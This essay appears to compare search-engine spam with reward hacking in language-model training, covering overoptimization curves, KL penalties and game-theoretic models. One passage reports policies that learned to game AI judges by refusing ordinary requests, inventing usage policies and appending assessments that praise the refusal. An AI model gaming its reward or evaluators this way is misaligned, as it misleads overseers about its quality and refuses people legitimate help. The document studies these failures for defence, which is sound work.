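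According to *Rethinking Search Engines and Recommendation Systems* (Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2019), efforts to reverse engineer ranking functions have often had little success. Publishers can still copy pages that ranked well before. In a mathematical model, this is an equilibrium strategy, meaning that no publisher gains by abandoning it alone. Tennenholtz and Kurland also ran a small competition in which students wrote documents for given queries, saw the rankings after each round and could earn bonus points for winning. The students made their documents more like those that had won earlier rounds.

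A model in training gets far more information than a search spammer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on scores from language-model judges. Their runs lasted up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, so a model could receive more than 1.2 million scores in about 120 hours. A site owner who tests one change a week gets 52 results a year. The judges rated answers in whole numbers from 0 to 9, but the researchers averaged these numbers, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, so even a slight shift in those probabilities could change the reward.

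For this reason, secrecy protects a reward much less than it protects a search ranking. It can still protect a separate test, as long as the test's scores are never used in training.

### The price of an exploit

Search engines also fight spam by making it unprofitable. A site owner pays for links before knowing whether Google will count them, so buying links loses money on average if Google ignores enough of them.

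A policy loses no reward by trying an exploit. Suppose an exploit adds 0.5 to the reward, and a detector catches 80% of its uses and cancels the gain. The exploit still earns 0.1 on average, so training keeps reinforcing it. At a detection rate of 99%, it still earns 0.005. Cancelling the gain from detected exploits, as Google's later version of Penguin did by ignoring bad links, is therefore a weaker defence in training than in search. The developer has to subtract a penalty for detected exploits or penalise changes in the policy's behaviour, as a KL penalty does. The usefulness of a KL penalty depends on how far a policy can move before exploitation outweighs improvement.

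### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured this in their 2022 experiments on overoptimization. With d again the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, reinforcement learning produced a different curve from the one already given for best-of-n selection:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Each method has its own fitted constants. A higher α means larger gains, and a higher β means that exploitation reduces them sooner. To find the peak under reinforcement learning, set the slope to zero:

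$$\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d^*)=\beta d^*$$

With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the true reward peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.4, where it is 0.2 × 7.4 = 1.48.

| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 |
| 12 | 144 | 1.24 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |

The proxy reward keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watches only that score won't know when to stop. Finding the peak requires occasional checks by a more trustworthy judge.

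KL divergence is a poor way to compare best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. Even picking the best of 60,000 answers produces a KL divergence of only about 10, because each answer comes from the starting model. Reinforcement learning builds each update on the previous one, so the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy produced better answers and gained less from optimization, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In that test, at least, the more capable policy did not exploit the reward model more.

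Later work extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for true quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* added the amount of preference data. With M human or simulated comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

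$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Developers should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of M. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range in the experiments, roughly doubles log M and raises the ceiling on the gain by about 40%. These experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they did not test the formula in policy training.

Periodically retraining the reward model looks more effective in theory. Gao and colleagues calculated the result of covering a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the true reward is βd log k higher than with a single stage. In the example, two stages of 3.7 would give 2.50 instead of 1.48. The researchers did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail for very short stages.

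### Later findings on KL penalties

In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty did no better than stopping early, and Liu and colleagues also found that it did not improve their policies. But *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without. The penalty became unnecessary after the researchers fine-tuned the reward model to be more cautious. These findings are compatible because a KL penalty helps when nothing else stops a run from going too far, but may add little for a developer who can recognize the peak and stop there.

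A KL penalty can also preserve faults that training would have reduced. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a setting in which training made exploits less common among accepted answers. A stronger KL penalty removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it kept the policy close to the starting model's mixture of genuine solutions and exploits.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes steering training toward policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. Reward models tended to be more accurate for these policies, and the method beat a KL penalty in varied experiments.

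A KL penalty can fail completely if a reward model makes enormous errors often enough, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved. Suppose a policy uses an exploit in a share a of its answers, while the starting model used it with a much smaller probability q. The KL divergence is then approximately

$$a\log\frac{a}{q}$$

If training raises the share of answers that use an exploit from one in a million to 1%, this adds only about 0.09 to the KL divergence from the original model. If the reward for those answers is 1,000 points too high, the average reward rises by 10, although the other 99% of answers are no better than before. When errors in the reward have a heavy tail, a policy can gain any amount of false reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. When the errors have a light tail and are independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty leads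 to real improvement.

Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have added 13.35 to the KL divergence but only about 0.02 to the average reward, too little to justify the added divergence. However, the more reassuring theorem requires reward errors to be independent of true quality, and they doubted that this holds in practice.

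### Strategic classification

A KL penalty reduces the policy's reward for changing, and existing theory covers people who face a similar penalty when they change to get a better score. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a Jury that publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant who knows the rule and can change some features, with a known amount subtracted from the Contestant's payoff for each change. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so the Contestant makes a change only if the amount subtracted is less than 2. The Jury wants its verdict to be right about the original features.

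In one example, a school uses the number of books in a family's home to predict a child's success. Suppose the school wants families with at least 40 books, and each extra book costs 0.1. If it publishes a cutoff of 40, a family with 21 books can buy 19 more for 1.9 and get in. A cutoff of 59 admits exactly the families that started with at least 40, though some of them must buy books they won't read.

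Hardt and colleagues proved that for costs of this kind, called separable costs, an efficient algorithm can learn a rule arbitrarily close to the best one against gaming. For general costs, finding even a close approximation to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in every case unless P = NP. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic, because they imply that for any two sets of features, changing one into the other is free in at least one direction.

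The order of moves fits reward training, since the developer usually fixes the reward model before the policy adapts to it. The limit on gaming fits less well. No family will pay 2 or more, so the school can put its cutoff out of reach. A KL penalty sets no such limit. Under the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, an exploit that adds 2 to the reward becomes e^(2/β) times as likely relative to other answers, where β is now the penalty's weight. That is about 55 times at β = 0.5 and 2.7 times at β = 2. Raising β weakens the incentive to exploit the reward but never removes it.

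The Jury's goal is the part of the comparison that fits training worst. The Jury tries to judge the original features despite the changes, but a policy has no original answer separate from the one it writes. Developers want the policy to change, provided its answers improve.

### Ranking games among publishers

Publishers also respond to one another. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) studies games in which publishers choose topics and are rewarded when their page ranks first. Suppose omelets and soup are equally popular topics. Publisher A can write about omelets with quality 0.51 or soup with quality 0.50. Publisher B can write only about omelets, with quality 0.50.

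If the search engine always puts the better page first, A writes about omelets and earns 0.51. B earns nothing, and nobody finds a page about soup. If the engine tosses a coin between pages of nearly equal quality, A can expect only 0.255 from omelets and switches to soup. The total value to searchers rises from 0.51 to 1.00. Ben Basat and colleagues proved that always ranking by quality can lose up to half of the possible value, but that with two publishers, a partly random rule secures at least 59% of it.

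The theory assumes that publishers benefit exactly when searchers do, so it leaves out the conflict of interest behind spam. It also depends on rivals who make separate decisions. Answers in a GRPO group compete in a limited sense, because each one's advantage depends on the others' scores, but the same policy generates them all. The coin toss gives two nearly equal pages the same expected payoff. That idea is still useful in training, where a developer can get the same effect without randomness by giving nearly equal answers the same score, as Viswanathan and colleagues did.

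*The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) considers games in which publishers want to rank first but also to stay close to their original documents, much as a KL penalty keeps a policy close to its starting model. Under ranking by relevance, these games often fail to converge, because one publisher's edit gives another a reason to respond. This result doesn't carry over to a single policy trained on a fixed reward either, because the policy has no rival to respond to.

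Much of this theory assumes that publishers know the ranking function. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) still makes this assumption and compares it to attacks with full access to a model. A policy that has received a million scores in training is closer to knowing its reward function than most real publishers are to knowing the ranking function.

### Effort per item and the last word

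Marinos pointed out that a manipulator can put far more effort into a page than the search engine can. This need not be true in training, where the judge can match the effort of the model being trained, called the policy. Liu and colleagues used reasoning judges, which write out their thinking before scoring, and gave them as many machines as they used to train the policy. A judge could write up to 4,096 tokens about an answer of at most 2,048.

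The policies exploited these judges anyway. They learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. So manipulators can keep an advantage even when the effort per item is equal. A policy can apply what it learns from one answer to the next, while the judge stays the same for the whole run.

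Reinforcement could produce the invented usage policy without any intention to deceive, even though it looks deliberate. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 systems were too weak to cause adversarial Goodhart failure, and warned that it might break the trends they had fitted. A model with its own aims would be more like a spammer, but the models in these experiments need not have such aims.

Marinos also thought that defenders had an advantage because they keep the final judgment and the element of surprise. Model developers have more of this advantage than search engines do. Google could lower J. C. Penney's rankings, but it could not take back the Christmas traffic. A developer can return to an earlier checkpoint or discard a model before anybody uses it.

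Developers can also change the reward during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model periodically reads the policy's recent answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then applies these penalties to every new answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually worsened results on outside benchmarks. The changing penalties allowed longer training and produced better results, even when the researchers also retrained the reward model on the habits they had found.

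A developer's final say over a model helps only if the developer notices the problem. Liu and colleagues tested their policies with gpt-oss-120b, the stronger model that had supplied the judges' training labels, and it also gave the false refusals high scores. Only reading the answers revealed the exploit. Discarding a model may not remove its behavior if developers have already used its outputs to train the next one, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

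### Search lessons that carry over

Lessons about scoring formulas carry over best from search spam to model training, because they don't depend on who is optimizing or why. A ceiling on the total score limits what a spammer gains by repeating keywords and what a model gains by repeating steps. Signs of authority also still need to be verified, and fresh labels and judges that make different mistakes are still useful.

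Deterrence works less well on a model in training than on a search spammer. A store's managers can read Google's rules and consider the risk of a penalty before deciding whether to buy links. In training, a penalty works only when a detector applies it to answers the model has sampled. A written rule has no effect until developers build it into the prompts, the training data or the score.

Keeping a test secret is still useful when the test is kept out of training, but the secrecy loses some of its value whenever developers choose a model by its test score. Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints is a kind of best-of-n selection, and it favours checkpoints that happen to benefit from the test's errors. With only 20 candidates, the selection pressure is far weaker than in a training run with a million scores.
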